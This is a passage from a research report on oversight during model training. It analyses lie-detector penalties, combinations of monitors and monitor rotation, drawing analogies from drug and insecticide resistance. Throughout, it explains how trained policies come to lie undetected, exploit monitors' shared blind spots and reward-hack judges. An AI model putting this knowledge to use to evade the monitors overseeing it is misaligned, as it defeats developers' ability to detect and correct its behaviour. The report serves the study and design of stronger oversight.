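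By the same argument, policies should have an incentive to lie at any TPR below 100%, since some lies would still earn a reward of 2. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge this. Policies became honest anyway partly because the reward model behind GRPO had to infer from examples which lies the probe misses. At a TPR of 70%, about 17,500 of the 58,500 training pairs contain an undetected lie, but at 99% fewer than 600 do. When the researchers gave a reward model the exact rewards to learn from, the TPR at which policies turned honest rose from about 60% to 75%. This reward model recognised about 55% of undetected lies at a TPR of 70% and 35% at 88%. Over that range the deception rate fell from about 90% to 25%, and Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's weaker recognition explains the whole drop.

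The KL penalty also mattered, mainly when the detector was weak. At a TPR of about 68%, policies trained with a beta below 0.05 told undetected lies in roughly 90% of responses, and deception fell towards zero as beta increased. At a TPR of about 91%, beta made much less difference. With the weakest penalty, a beta of 0.001, the lies converged on a single template with a few words changed each time. DPO policies trained at a TPR of about 90% lied in fewer than 10% of responses at every beta.

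The default beta of 0.1 is probably too weak to have produced the honest policies on its own. If the reward model had learned the rewards exactly, an undetected lie would earn 1 more than the truth. By the earlier formula, training to the optimum would then multiply the ratio of undetected lies to truthful answers by e^10, or about 22,000. The honest results therefore seem to depend on the reward model underestimating the reward gap, or on training stopping well short of the optimum. A developer should not count on either in a longer run with a better reward model.

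Most of the deceptive policies' responses scored just low enough to pass the threshold used in labelling, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A stricter threshold would have caught many of them, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector with a true positive rate above 90% on relevant data, an algorithm like DPO, strong regularisation towards an honest reference model, and additional held-out monitors. Their study has important limits, as it used one dataset and a fixed formula in place of human labellers, and the detector's training data matched the data it later labelled. The Llama models had also already learned to be fairly honest, and the dataset did not measure how useful an honest answer was.

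### Larger models

In a follow-up from the same group, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested the method on much larger models. They used five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion. They kept the dataset and rewards but trained with a variant of GRPO. They adjusted the KL penalty continuously so that every policy ended at about the same KL divergence from its reference model, 0.15, because a fixed penalty would have let models of different sizes move by different amounts.

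Deception was still much lower at every model size when the true positive rate (TPR) was 90% or more. At the same TPR, larger models also had less undetected deception. With a TPR of 99%, it fell from 34% of responses in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. This trend was reliable at TPRs of 80% and above but weak at lower ones, and the researchers ran few experiments on the largest model.

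Undetected deception of 14% seems high for a detector that catches 99% of lies, but the way Hollinsworth and colleagues count may partly explain it. They treat a lie as undetected if the probe scores it below 0.999, whatever threshold they used in labelling. A TPR of 99% requires a much lower threshold, so the labelling detector might have flagged some of those lies. The 14% figure measures how many lies scored below 0.999 after training, not how many evaded the detector that shaped the rewards.

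Better detectors do not fully explain the trend, because the researchers compared models at the same TPR. At TPRs up to 80%, the larger reward models distinguished undetected lies from honest answers better, and gave the lies higher scores. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a policy's final deception depended about equally on this preference and on how deceptive its reference model was. Larger reference models lied less, and the KL limit kept the policies near them, so larger models might lose this advantage in training that moves them much further from the reference.

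### The price in false positives

Raising the TPR of a given detector also raises its false positive rate (FPR). In the 2025 experiments, the TPR was about 91% at an FPR of 1%, and a TPR above 99% required an FPR above 10%. False positives therefore limit how strong a monitor can be, much as toxicity limits the dose of a drug.

The cost depends on what happens to flagged responses. In the main version of the method, each one goes to an expensive labeller, which can still be a good use of money. Cundy and Gleave give an example in which 10% of 120,000 responses are lies and the probe has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%. About 18,000 expensive labels, including those needed to train the probe, lower the average reward for lying to −0.4. Assigning the same number of labels at random would leave it at about 1.5, which is higher than the reward for telling the truth. Both figures assume that the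 policy doesn't learn to evade the probe.

False positives rise sharply when the detector's training data differs from the data it labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried probes trained on two other sets of statements: MASK, which puts models under pressure to deceive, and TrueFalseFacts, a collection of simple factual claims. The table gives each probe's FPR on DolusChat at a TPR of 90%. The last column applies that FPR to a hypothetical batch of 100,000 responses, 1,000 of them lies.

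| Model and probe training data | FPR | Truthful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, DolusChat | 0.3% | About 300 |
| Llama, MASK | 3.7% | About 3,700 |
| Llama, TrueFalseFacts | 14% | About 13,900 |
| Qwen, DolusChat | 1.9% | About 1,900 |
| Qwen, MASK | 43–67% | About 42,600–66,300 |

Each probe would catch 900 of the 1,000 lies. About a quarter of the responses flagged by the best probe would be truthful, compared with almost all of those flagged by the worst. False positives also depend on the source of the text. When the researchers trained a probe on other models' answers and applied it to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own answers, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at high true positive rates.

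A cheaper version of the method, SOLiD-Defer, skips the expensive labeller and gives every flagged response a reward of −1, even if it is true. False alarms then reduce the reward for honesty directly. If all lies were equally detectable, the truth would earn 1 − 2f on average and lies 2 − 3t, so honesty would win when

t > (1 + 2f) ÷ 3

At an FPR of 50%, the threshold rises from one-third to two-thirds. A detector with a TPR of 99% is still well above that, which fits Hollinsworth and colleagues' finding that the cheaper version did no worse than the full one when using a transferred probe with an FPR of up to about 50%. In an earlier pilot by Cundy and Gleave, deception rose again at TPRs between 90% and 100%, where false positives were common, but only one policy stood out and the pattern did not recur in the larger study. The method's developers still advise using the cheaper version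 mainly when the FPR is low.

### Whether the threshold should rise with capability

Greater model capability can both raise and lower the necessary TPR. More capable models need fewer examples to learn which lies a detector misses, so Cundy and Gleave expected reward models to exploit those lies even at high TPRs. But the larger models in these experiments lied less to begin with, and their lies were easier to detect from their activations. On balance, the 2026 results give no reason to require a higher TPR for larger models trained in this way.

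A detector's true positive rate (TPR) can depend on which kinds of lie it is tested on. Anthropic trained detectors on half of its categories of lies and tested them on the rest. The probability that a detector ranked a lie above an honest answer was about 0.95 for the kinds of lie it was trained on, but only 0.70 to 0.75 for the others. A detector that easily meets a 90% TPR standard on its own test set may therefore fall far below it on a kind of lie that the policy discovers during training.

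Lies that come from training may be even harder to detect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes tests of four detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. The researchers also fine-tuned 13 models to hide particular behaviours, such as deliberately doing badly at mathematics. On these models, the detectors that relied on activations or word probabilities did much worse. Their median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, according to *Did you lie?*, a post about the same work.

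Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of honest answers that a detector leaves unflagged, so 0.5 is no better than chance. At an FPR of 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.85 would mean a TPR of 71%, roughly where Cundy and Gleave's policies switched between honesty and lying. A balanced accuracy of 0.65 would mean a TPR of 31%, too low for training to favor honesty even if every lie were equally detectable. These models had learned to lie, but not to evade a detector. *Did you lie?* (2026) leaves training directly against the detectors for later work, and such training would probably lower the detection rate further. A developer who adopts a 90% standard should therefore measure the detection rate on models trained to lie, using kinds of lie absent from the detector's training data.

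## Combinations: several monitors at once

A developer who cannot find one monitor strong enough for training might combine several weaker ones. Doctors and farmers combine treatments because an organism that resists one will usually die from another. Similarly, two monitors can remove the reward for hacks that fool only one of them. But hacks that fool both keep their full reward, and training can find them even if they are rare at first.

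### Why doctors and farmers combine treatments

Suppose an infection contains 100 million tuberculosis bacteria, and one in a million resists drug A and one in a million resists drug B. About 100 resist each drug, so either drug alone leaves survivors that can multiply. If the two kinds of resistance arise independently, only one bacterium in a trillion resists both, and the chance that this infection contains one is about 1 in 10,000. Doctors saw resistance emerge within months when they gave streptomycin alone in the 1940s, and standard treatment now starts with four drugs. HIV can become resistant to some single drugs within weeks, but combinations, usually of three drugs, can suppress it for many years. Many Bt crops now produce two or more toxins for the same reason.

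This protection has three conditions. First, each part must work well alone. Doctors avoid adding a single new drug to a failing tuberculosis treatment because, if the bacteria already resist the other drugs, the new one will be the only effective drug. Second, there must be no cross-resistance. Resistance to one Bt toxin can also protect insects against similar toxins, so plant breeders look for pairs that bind to different sites in the gut. Third, all parts must be present throughout. HIV drugs leave the body at different speeds, so a patient who stops taking all of them at the same time may have only one left in the blood for days or weeks.

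### What redundant killing leaves out

Researchers call this protection redundant killing, because a susceptible insect would have died from either insecticide. Madgwick and Kanitz (2022), in *Beyond redundant kill*, argue that it is only part of how insecticide mixtures work. In their model, a share x of the insects meets the insecticides, and each insecticide kills a share m of the susceptible insects that meet it. The survival rates are:

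| Insect | One insecticide | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 1 − xm | 1 − x(1 − (1 − m)²) |
| Resistant to one insecticide | 1 | 1 − xm |

The higher the second row is relative to the first, the faster resistance spreads. The mixture lowers both rows. It slows resistance by killing insects that resist one insecticide, but it also speeds resistance up by killing more of the susceptible insects that compete with them. Madgwick and Kanitz call the second effect "additional kill".

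The next table applies their formulas to resistance that starts at one in a billion. It shows how many generations pass before half the insects are resistant, both when farmers use two insecticides one after the other and when they mix them.

| Share of insects exposed | Share each insecticide kills | One after the other | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 64 | 448 |
| 80% | 95% | 29 | 120 |
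| 80% | 50% | 81 | 51 |
| 100% | 95% | 14 | 7 |

With strong insecticides and a large refuge, the mixture lasts seven times as long, but with no refuge it lasts half as long. The weak mixture in the third row also fails sooner, though it kills 60% of susceptible insects in the meantime instead of 40%. If farmers dilute a mixture until it kills no more susceptible insects than one insecticide would, it always lasts longer in this model. Madgwick and Kanitz, who both work for the pesticide maker Syngenta, conclude that mixtures are better in theory than sequences or rotations, which they treat as equivalent, but that the theory still needs experimental tests.

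By this report's analysis, redundant monitors can help even without a refuge. In the last row, an insect that resists one insecticide has only a 5% chance of survival, but that is 20 times the chance of a susceptible insect, so resistance spreads. In training, a hack that fools one monitor must outcompete honest answers as well as open hacks. Suppose honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.6 and hacks earn 1 before penalties. Each monitor catches 90% of the hacks that don't fool it, and the penalty is 1 if either monitor flags an attempt. A hack that fools one monitor then earns 0.1 on average, which is ten times as much as an open hack but far less than an honest attempt, so training still favours honesty.

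### What two monitors miss together

Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers, and the developer penalises a response if either monitor flags it.

| Relation between errors | Hacks that both miss | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 9.75% |
| Half of each monitor's errors shared | 5% | 7.5% |
| All shared | 10% | 5% |

When monitors' errors are independent, their miss rates multiply while their false positive rates nearly add up. If they share half their errors, a second monitor only halves the misses, and more monitors of the same kind may not help much further. For example, if 5% of hacks look innocent in the final code, no number of monitors that read only the final code will catch them.

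These percentages describe the hacks a policy writes before training. During training, the hacks that the monitors miss make up a growing share of those that remain, as with a single monitor. A blind spot of 1% can therefore eventually do as much damage as one of 5%, if the policy finds it.

The policy is still less likely to find a smaller blind spot in a short run. Suppose a run contains 128,000 responses and one in 1,000 is a hack. If training did not change that rate, the policy would write about 128 hacks. One monitor would miss about 13 of them. Two monitors with independent errors would both miss about 1.3, which leaves a 72% chance that at least one hack earns its full reward. If the monitors shared half their errors, that chance would be over 99%.

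Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how much the size of a blind spot matters. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with another language model, the judge, as the only source of reward. Judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single bracket. Before training, they multiplied how often the model wrote each worthless pattern by how often the judge accepted it. This product, which they call exposure, is the expected number of rewarded examples per step. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited a pattern, the first one it exploited had the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

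The time until exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over within 300 steps. If these results extend to pairs of monitors, which Lyu and colleagues did not test, a pattern would take about ten times as long to take over when a second monitor catches nine-tenths of its instances. That could prevent exploitation in a short run.

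This protection has limits. In four further runs in the study, the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule, and the policy exploited another. In some runs, the policy later replaced the first successful pattern with one that the judge accepted more often, even though the second had started with a lower exposure. The researchers had fine-tuned the policy to produce these patterns, which were otherwise too rare to take hold.

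A monitor has a blind spot only if its errors follow a pattern. Wong and colleagues built simulated monitors that made only random errors. At accuracies of 70% and 90%, these monitors suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. If two monitors made random, independent errors, the 1% joint miss rate would still hold after training. Real monitors make systematic errors, so a developer cannot rely on that rate.

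### What each rule for combining scores rewards

A developer also has to turn several suspicion scores into one penalty. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists three rules that earlier researchers tried with groups of reward models: take the average, take the worst score, or adjust the average for disagreement. A simpler option is to penalise any response that at least one monitor flags.

The next table compares three of these rules for monitors A and B, using invented scores. A hack earns 1 before the penalty, and an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average. The "any flag" rule subtracts 1 if either score is above 0.5. The "average" rule subtracts the mean of the two scores, and the "worst case" rule subtracts the higher one.

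| Response | Scores from A and B | Any flag | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Honest attempt that B wrongly flags | 0.1, 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Open hack | 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hack that fools A only | 0.1, 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Hack just under both thresholds | 0.45, 0.45 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Hack that fools both | 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

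Every rule gives its highest reward to a hack that fools both monitors, but the rules differ in how they treat partial evasion. Under averaging, the reward rises from 0.1 to 0.5 when a hack fools one monitor, then to 0.9 when it fools both, so training can reinforce one evasive habit at a time. The other two rules give no extra reward for fooling A alone. Both habits must therefore appear in the same response before either increases the reward, which is far rarer when the habits are independent.

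Averaging two monitors' scores resembles what Madgwick and Kanitz call a mosaic, in which farmers spray some fields with one insecticide and some with the other. Scoring each response with one monitor chosen at random would give the same average reward as averaging both scores. Neither averaging nor a mosaic provides redundant killing, because an insect that resists one insecticide survives wherever farmers spray only that one. A larger penalty can restore the redundancy, but it must grow with the number of monitors, because when only one of ten monitors catches a hack, averaging cuts the penalty to a tenth.

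*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem, in which fixed weights on the parts of a reward can steer training towards whichever part is easiest to earn, even when every part is valid. In its mathematics experiment, responses became much shorter, which is consistent with the policy having learned to give brief answers in the right format. Averaging monitors would similarly train the policy mainly to fool the weaker one.

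The stricter rules also have drawbacks. An honest answer that one monitor scores as suspicious is penalized more under the worst-case rule than under averaging, and most under the any-flag rule. Once a hack scores below both thresholds, the any-flag rule also provides no incentive to lower its scores further. As in the lie-detector experiments, a stricter threshold could later catch many of these hacks. Adjusting for disagreement can amount to the worst-case rule, because with two monitors the average plus the standard deviation equals the higher score.

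*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compares several rules for combining scores from real judges. A small language model wrote 32 candidate answers to each mathematics problem, five judges scored them, and each rule selected one. The average selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the test problems and the worst-case rule for 10.8%, a difference too small to be reliable. The best single judge selected a correct answer for 7.5%. The experiment provides little evidence about partial evasion, because the model did not learn from the scores and so could not develop evasive habits. Only 3% of its answers were correct, which also left few correct answers to select.

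### Why agreement between monitors proves little

The same paper explains why a developer can't detect a shared blind spot by comparing the monitors' scores. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a part c that all judges share and a part u of its own, all independent of each other. For J judges:

variance of the average error = variance of c + (variance of u) ÷ J

expected disagreement = (variance of u) × (J − 1) ÷ J

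Adding judges reduces the effect of their individual errors but not of the error they share. The shared error doesn't appear in the second formula, so judges can agree closely and all be wrong. If every judge scores a response one point too high, the scores look the same as if the response were one point better. Only outside evidence, such as a hidden test, can reveal the shared error.

Afrin and Shihab express the loss as an effective number of judges:

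effective number = J ÷ (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. For the monitors that share half of their misses, the correlation is about 0.44, so the pair is worth about 1.4 independent monitors. In a test with judges from several model families, a panel of four was worth about 1.5. If the correlation stayed the same, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 1.8.

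*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training. As a developer adds reward models that don't share a bias, the trained policy's true reward approaches the best possible value, and the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of reward models. If the reward models share a bias, the policy converges on what their biased average rewards. Reward models fine-tuned from the same base model are especially likely to share errors.

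Using different models doesn't guarantee independence either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that the evaluators in a varied panel can share a preference for long answers or familiar phrasing. It recommends testing whether tricks that work on one evaluator also work on the others, rather than relying on how often they agree. A developer choosing a second monitor should therefore measure how many of the first monitor's misses it catches, because a moderately accurate monitor that catches most of them is more useful than a very accurate one that catches few.

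### Training against several monitors

Afrin and Shihab cite earlier studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that using several reward models together often reduces the exploitation of their errors. This worked better when the models already differed before reward-model fine-tuning, but every model still shared some failures.

In a more recent test, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics and rewarded it when evaluators judged its answers correct. When the model judged its own answers, accuracy rose above 90%. In longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising.

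They then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators: the model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy again collapsed late in training because the policy found empty forms of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

The averaging rule in this experiment was stricter than an ordinary average because it averaged the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities. If three evaluators give an answer a 99% chance of being correct and one gives it 1%, the ordinary average is about 75%, but averaging the logarithms gives about 31%. One low probability could therefore greatly reduce the combined score, yet the policy still found answers that scored well. The experiment did not test the worst-case or any-flag rules, which might have delayed the collapse.

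The same researchers had more success when they returned to the model that judged its own work and included the correct answer in 1% of the evaluation prompts. Accuracy then fell only slightly in long training, and it remained stable when 10% of the prompts included the answer. Known answers are a useful addition because, unlike the evaluators' judgments, they aren't affected by convincing but wrong reasoning. However, the policy and the evaluator were the same model here, so the known answers may have helped by changing the evaluator too, which couldn't happen with a fixed monitor.

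Monitors that read different things may share fewer errors than several monitors that read the same text. Anthropic found in 2025 that tactics a model could use to evade a monitor of only its reasoning or only its outputs failed when both were monitored. However, the monitor was nearly as capable as the model. A developer training a model beyond the level of any available monitor would not have this advantage.

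It is unclear how much the capability gap itself matters. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied 12 pairings of small policies and judges. Policies fooled a judge less thoroughly if the judge had been better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training, but the study could not separate the effect of the judge's own quality from that of its lead over the policy. Across model families, a judge's size was a poor predictor of how thoroughly it would be fooled. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of initially detectable wrong answers that later got through ranged from 37% to 85%.

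*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports an argument by Josh Levy that some experiments made evasion too easy. Baker and colleagues trained against a monitor that read the policy's reasoning but not its actions, so the policy could satisfy the monitor by changing what it wrote about a hack without changing the hack. If the monitor had also seen the actions, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than disguising both the reasoning and the actions. The same objection applies to Anwar and colleagues' experiments, in which the monitor never read the submitted code.

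A monitor that sees a policy's actions can still miss hacks. The judges used by Wong and colleagues read the complete code, including the part that replaced the tests, and most policies still learned to hack. Hacks developed against one judge also fooled judges that were not used in training. The policies wrote no chain of thought, so the study could not test whether a second monitor reading their reasoning would have made evasion harder.

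## Rotation: changing or retraining the monitor

A developer with several monitors could use them one at a time and switch between them during training. This takes less computing than running every monitor on every response, and it is meant to give the policy less time to adapt to any one of them. Farmers rotate insecticides and hospitals rotate antibiotics for similar reasons. In most models of insecticide resistance, however, rotation does no better than using the treatments together and often does worse, and a simple calculation suggests the same for training. Retraining differs from rotation because it produces a new monitor adapted to the policy's current behaviour.

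### Four ways to use several treatments

Rotation means switching between treatments on a planned schedule, whether or not resistance has appeared. According to *Management of insecticide resistance in the major Aedes vectors of arboviruses* (Dusfour, Vontas and colleagues, 2019), the main assumption is that resistance makes insects less fit where the insecticide is absent. Resistance to one insecticide should then decline while another is in use, though in practice it sometimes persists for years.

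The table compares rotation with three other strategies. The training counterparts and the calculations about training later in this section are this report's own analysis.

| Strategy | In pest control | Possible counterpart in training |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Switch insecticides on a schedule and return to earlier ones | Use each monitor for a set number of steps, in turn |
| Sequence | Use one insecticide until resistance reaches a set level, then change | Replace a monitor once hidden tests show that it misses too much |
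| Mosaic | Use different insecticides in different places at the same time | Choose a monitor at random for each response |
| Mixture | Expose every treated insect to all the insecticides at once | Run every monitor on each response and penalise any flag |

Mosquito-control programmes often change insecticide only after treatments start to fail. Dusfour and colleagues report that this "reactive alternation" slows resistance less than planned strategies do, because resistance genes are already common by the time programmes switch. A developer who waits for clear signs of evasion before changing the monitor would have the same problem, and could not detect the evasion earlier from the monitor's own scores.

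### How rotation compares with mixtures

The REX Consortium, which studies resistance management, reviewed 16 theoretical papers comparing mixtures with rotation. Mixtures delayed resistance longer in 14 of them, rotation did so in one, and the last was inconclusive. Sudo, Takahashi and colleagues (2017) report this count in *Optimal management strategy of insecticide resistance under various insect life histories*, but add that most field researchers remain sceptical of mixtures.

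They suggest several reasons for the scepticism. A mixture seems to intensify selection, whereas rotation seems to relax it. Many models also describe a single species, although pests differ in when they mate, when they move between fields and when they are exposed to the insecticide. Many predict only how long resistance takes to evolve, while a farmer also needs to know how many pests survive in the meantime.

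To address these doubts, Sudo and colleagues simulated 28 types of insect life history. When a tenth of fully susceptible insects survived each treatment, mixtures delayed resistance longest for every type. Rotation sometimes did better when the insecticides killed all fully susceptible insects, mainly if adults moved between fields and were exposed to the insecticide before mating. A mixture then leaves almost only insects that resist both insecticides, and these mate with each other. Rotation leaves some insects susceptible to the insecticide not in use, and they pass on that susceptibility. The Colorado potato beetle may fit this pattern. A policy's responses don't mate, so this advantage of rotation has no obvious counterpart in training.

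Most earlier models assumed that a single gene controls resistance to each insecticide. *Insecticide resistance management strategies for public health control of mosquitoes* (Hobbs, Weetman and Hastings, 2023) instead simulated resistance that depends on many genes, each with a small effect. It compared strategies for two insecticides under 220,000 sets of conditions. Each simulation ended when resistance had made both insecticides unusable, or after 500 generations, about 50 years for these mosquitoes.

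Rotations outlasted sequences in 14% of comparisons, sequences outlasted rotations in another 14%, and the two tied in the other 72%. Many of the ties occurred because both strategies reached the 500-generation limit. In the ties, rotation kept resistance lower, both on average and at its peak. When the two insecticides had identical properties, full-dose mixtures never did worse than either strategy, and they outlasted both in 34% of comparisons.

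Cross-resistance removed the small advantage that rotation had over sequences when neither insecticide had been used before, but mixtures kept their advantage. Hobbs and colleagues think this is partly because cross-resistance also harms the other strategies, since resistance to the insecticide in use carries over to the resting one. They still advise against combining insecticides with much cross-resistance. Monitors that read the same text often miss the same hacks, so rotating them will probably work about as well as rotation does in the simulations with cross-resistance.

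The simulations also make every strategy look easier than it is, because they assume that managers measure resistance without error and change insecticides without delay. Mixtures are expensive, so manufacturers are tempted to reduce the dose of each ingredient, but the simulations tested only full doses. The simulated managers withdrew an insecticide once more than 10% of mosquitoes survived a standard test, whereas real programmes often act much later.

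Field results suggest that rotation is at least better than relying on one insecticide. Dusfour and colleagues describe a large trial against malaria mosquitoes in Mexico that compared an annual rotation of three insecticides, a mosaic of two, and continued use of one. Resistance rose in all the villages, but stayed low and stable under the rotation and the mosaic, and rose quickly to much higher levels under the single insecticide. In West Africa, a programme against the blackflies that spread river blindness began rotating insecticides after it detected resistance. The resistance reversed, and the flies remained susceptible for more than 20 years. Neither case included a mixture, so these results do not settle the main dispute.

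### Cycling and mixing antibiotics in hospitals

Hospitals have tested the speed of rotation more directly. In antibiotic cycling, a ward mainly uses one type of antibiotic for weeks or months, then changes to another. In antibiotic mixing, different patients receive different antibiotics during the same period. Despite its name, mixing is closer to a mosaic than a mixture, because each patient receives one of the antibiotics rather than all of them. A trial of cycling against mixing therefore compares slow switching with fast switching and provides no evidence about combinations.

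van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing on antibiotic resistance*, compared the two in eight intensive care units in five European countries. The units used three types of antibiotic against suspected infections with Gram-negative bacteria, a group that includes *E. coli*. Each unit spent nine months cycling, with a change every six weeks, and nine months mixing, with a change for each consecutive course of treatment. The researchers randomised which came first and left a gap of at least a month between the two. Once a month, staff took swabs from every patient present to look for resistant bacteria.

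Resistant bacteria turned up in 168 of 745 patients during cycling (23%) and 184 of 853 during mixing (22%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3 percentage points in favour of cycling to 5 in favour of mixing, so the trial rules out a large difference but not a small one. The two schedules did lead units to use antibiotics differently. During cycling, for example, units used about twice as much of the carbapenem antibiotics when these were the preferred type. However, the three scheduled types made up only about 40% of all antibiotics used in the units. They also belong to the same broad family, the beta-lactams, so some kinds of resistance protect bacteria against more than one of them.

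A patient can acquire resistant bacteria without much change in the ward's total, so van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing*, reanalysed individual records from seven of the units. Among patients whose first culture showed no resistant bacteria, 7.3% acquired them during cycling and 5.1% during mixing. The difference was not statistically significant, though it was close after adjustment for age, length of stay and other factors. *Evaluation of a Mixing versus a Cycling Strategy of Antibiotic Use*, an earlier study of a single eight-bed unit, found a difference in the other direction, with 15.4% acquiring resistant bacteria during cycling and 19.3% during mixing once the researchers excluded an unrelated outbreak. That difference was not significant either.

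Cycling looks better in studies that compare it with ordinary practice. Abel zur Wiesch, Kouyos and colleagues (2014), in *Cycling Empirical Antibiotic Therapy in Hospitals*, combined the results of 11 studies. Cycling reduced resistant infections from about 27 to 20 per 1,000 patient-days, with each infection counted once for every scheduled drug it resisted. But the estimated reduction fell to 3, with a wide margin of error on both sides of zero, after the researchers adjusted for whether studies had excluded bacteria that patients brought in with them. Taking part in a study may also have changed how doctors prescribed. Beardmore, Peña-Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Antibiotic Cycling and Antibiotic Mixing*, judged that data from nearly 4 million patient-days were too variable to call either strategy a success.

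Theoretical models disagree on whether cycling drugs or mixing them works better. According to *Informed Switching Strongly Decreases the Prevalence of Antibiotic Resistance in Hospital Wards*, most theoretical papers agree that mixing almost always does better, because bacteria spreading between patients keep meeting different drugs. Abel zur Wiesch and colleagues got a different result when they assumed that doctors change a patient's drug once it fails. In their model, cycling with periods of about a month usually did better than mixing, very long periods did worse, and periods under five days made no difference. The average patient stayed almost seven days, so with such short periods the ward always contained patients on different drugs. *Antibiotic treatment protocols revisited* (Uecker and Bonhoeffer, 2021) reviews more than 20 years of such models and still calls the picture "surprisingly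 inconclusive and incomplete".

Antibiotic cycling in hospitals has two advantages that training lacks. Doctors can often see that a drug has failed because the patient gets worse, but a successful evasion looks like good behaviour. Wards also have a constant turnover of patients. *Evolutionary epidemiology models to predict the dynamics of antibiotic resistance* explains that when most new patients carry susceptible bacteria, those bacteria can displace resistant strains within weeks once conditions on the ward stop favouring resistance. A policy gets no similar inflow of honest behaviour unless the developer supplies it, for example with a KL penalty or training on honest solutions.

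### Fast rotation acts like an average penalty

Suppose a developer has three monitors, A, B and C, and switches between them so quickly that the policy changes very little while any one of them is active. A hack earns a reward of 1 before penalties, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, and a flag subtracts 1. A hack that k of the three monitors catch is flagged k/3 of the time, so its average reward is 1 − k/3.

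| Monitors that catch the hack | Reward under fast rotation | Reward if any flag counts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 0.67 | 0 |
| Two | 0.33 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

When training rotates among three monitors, a hack that only one of them catches earns more reward on average than an honest response, so training favours the hack. If all three monitors score every response and a single flag removes the reward, the same hack earns nothing. Neither scheme penalises a hack that all three miss.

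Under rotation, a heavy enough penalty can make the hack that only one monitor catches less rewarding than honesty. With no false alarms, the penalty must exceed 1.2 with three monitors and 4 with ten. A heavier penalty also makes each false alarm reduce the reward for honesty by more. Suppose each of the three monitors independently flags 5% of honest answers. Rotation then needs a penalty above about 1.41, and the any-flag rule needs one above about 0.47. Rotation flags fewer honest answers but penalizes each flag more, and at these minimum penalties false alarms reduce the reward for honesty by about 0.07 in either case. The main advantage of rotation is therefore that it uses less computing, since only one monitor has to read each response.

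Choosing a monitor at random for each response has the same average effect as fast rotation. It also prevents the policy from detecting which monitor is active, as long as the choice happens after the policy has generated its response. If the policy could detect the active monitor, it could learn a separate evasion for each one.

With GRPO, the developer could instead choose one monitor for each group of responses, but this slightly favours the hack. Suppose half the responses in a large group use the hack that only A catches and the rest are honest attempts. The hack's average advantage exceeds that of honest attempts by about 0.14 if the developer chooses a monitor for each response, and by about 0.23 if one monitor scores the whole group. The gap is larger in the second case because the standard deviation of the rewards is smaller in groups where the hack succeeds.

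### Slow rotation depends on forgetting

Slower rotation gives the policy time to adapt to each monitor in turn. In the idealised replicator equation, this makes no difference to the total change over a complete cycle. Take one unit of training time as the time in which a reward gap of 1 changes the logarithm of the ratio between hacks and honest answers by 1. If each monitor is active for T units, the hack that only A catches changes this logarithm by

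−0.6T + 0.4T + 0.4T = +0.2T

per cycle. The order and speed of the switches do not affect this sum. The ratio swings more widely when T is large, but evasion gains just as much overall as it would under the average penalty.

A KL penalty changes this result because it pulls the policy towards the reference model, gradually reducing the effect of earlier monitors. By the KL-penalty equation, the effect of a past reward gap on the logarithm halves every 0.69/β units. If each monitor is active for much longer than that, the policy adapts to the current monitor and retains little of its adaptation to previous ones. The next table shows where the ratio of hacks to honest answers would settle at β = 0.1, compared with the reference model.

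| Monitoring | Hacks per honest answer, relative to the reference model |
|---|---|
| All three monitors, any flag counts | About 1/400 |
| Fast rotation | About 2 times |
| Very slow rotation, while A is active | About 1/400 |
| Very slow rotation, while B or C is active | About 55 times |

A developer who stopped training during A's turn would get a model that rarely uses this hack. But there may be other hacks that only B or only C catches, and at least some of those would be common during A's turn, so no stopping point would be safe for every hack.

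With the weaker KL penalties that developers often use, this kind of forgetting almost disappears. At a beta of 0.0001, the effect of a past reward gap would take about 7,000 units to halve. A hack that starts at one in a million needs only about 35 units to become as common as honest answers while the active monitor misses it. Evasion would then decline mainly when a monitor that catches and penalises it returns.

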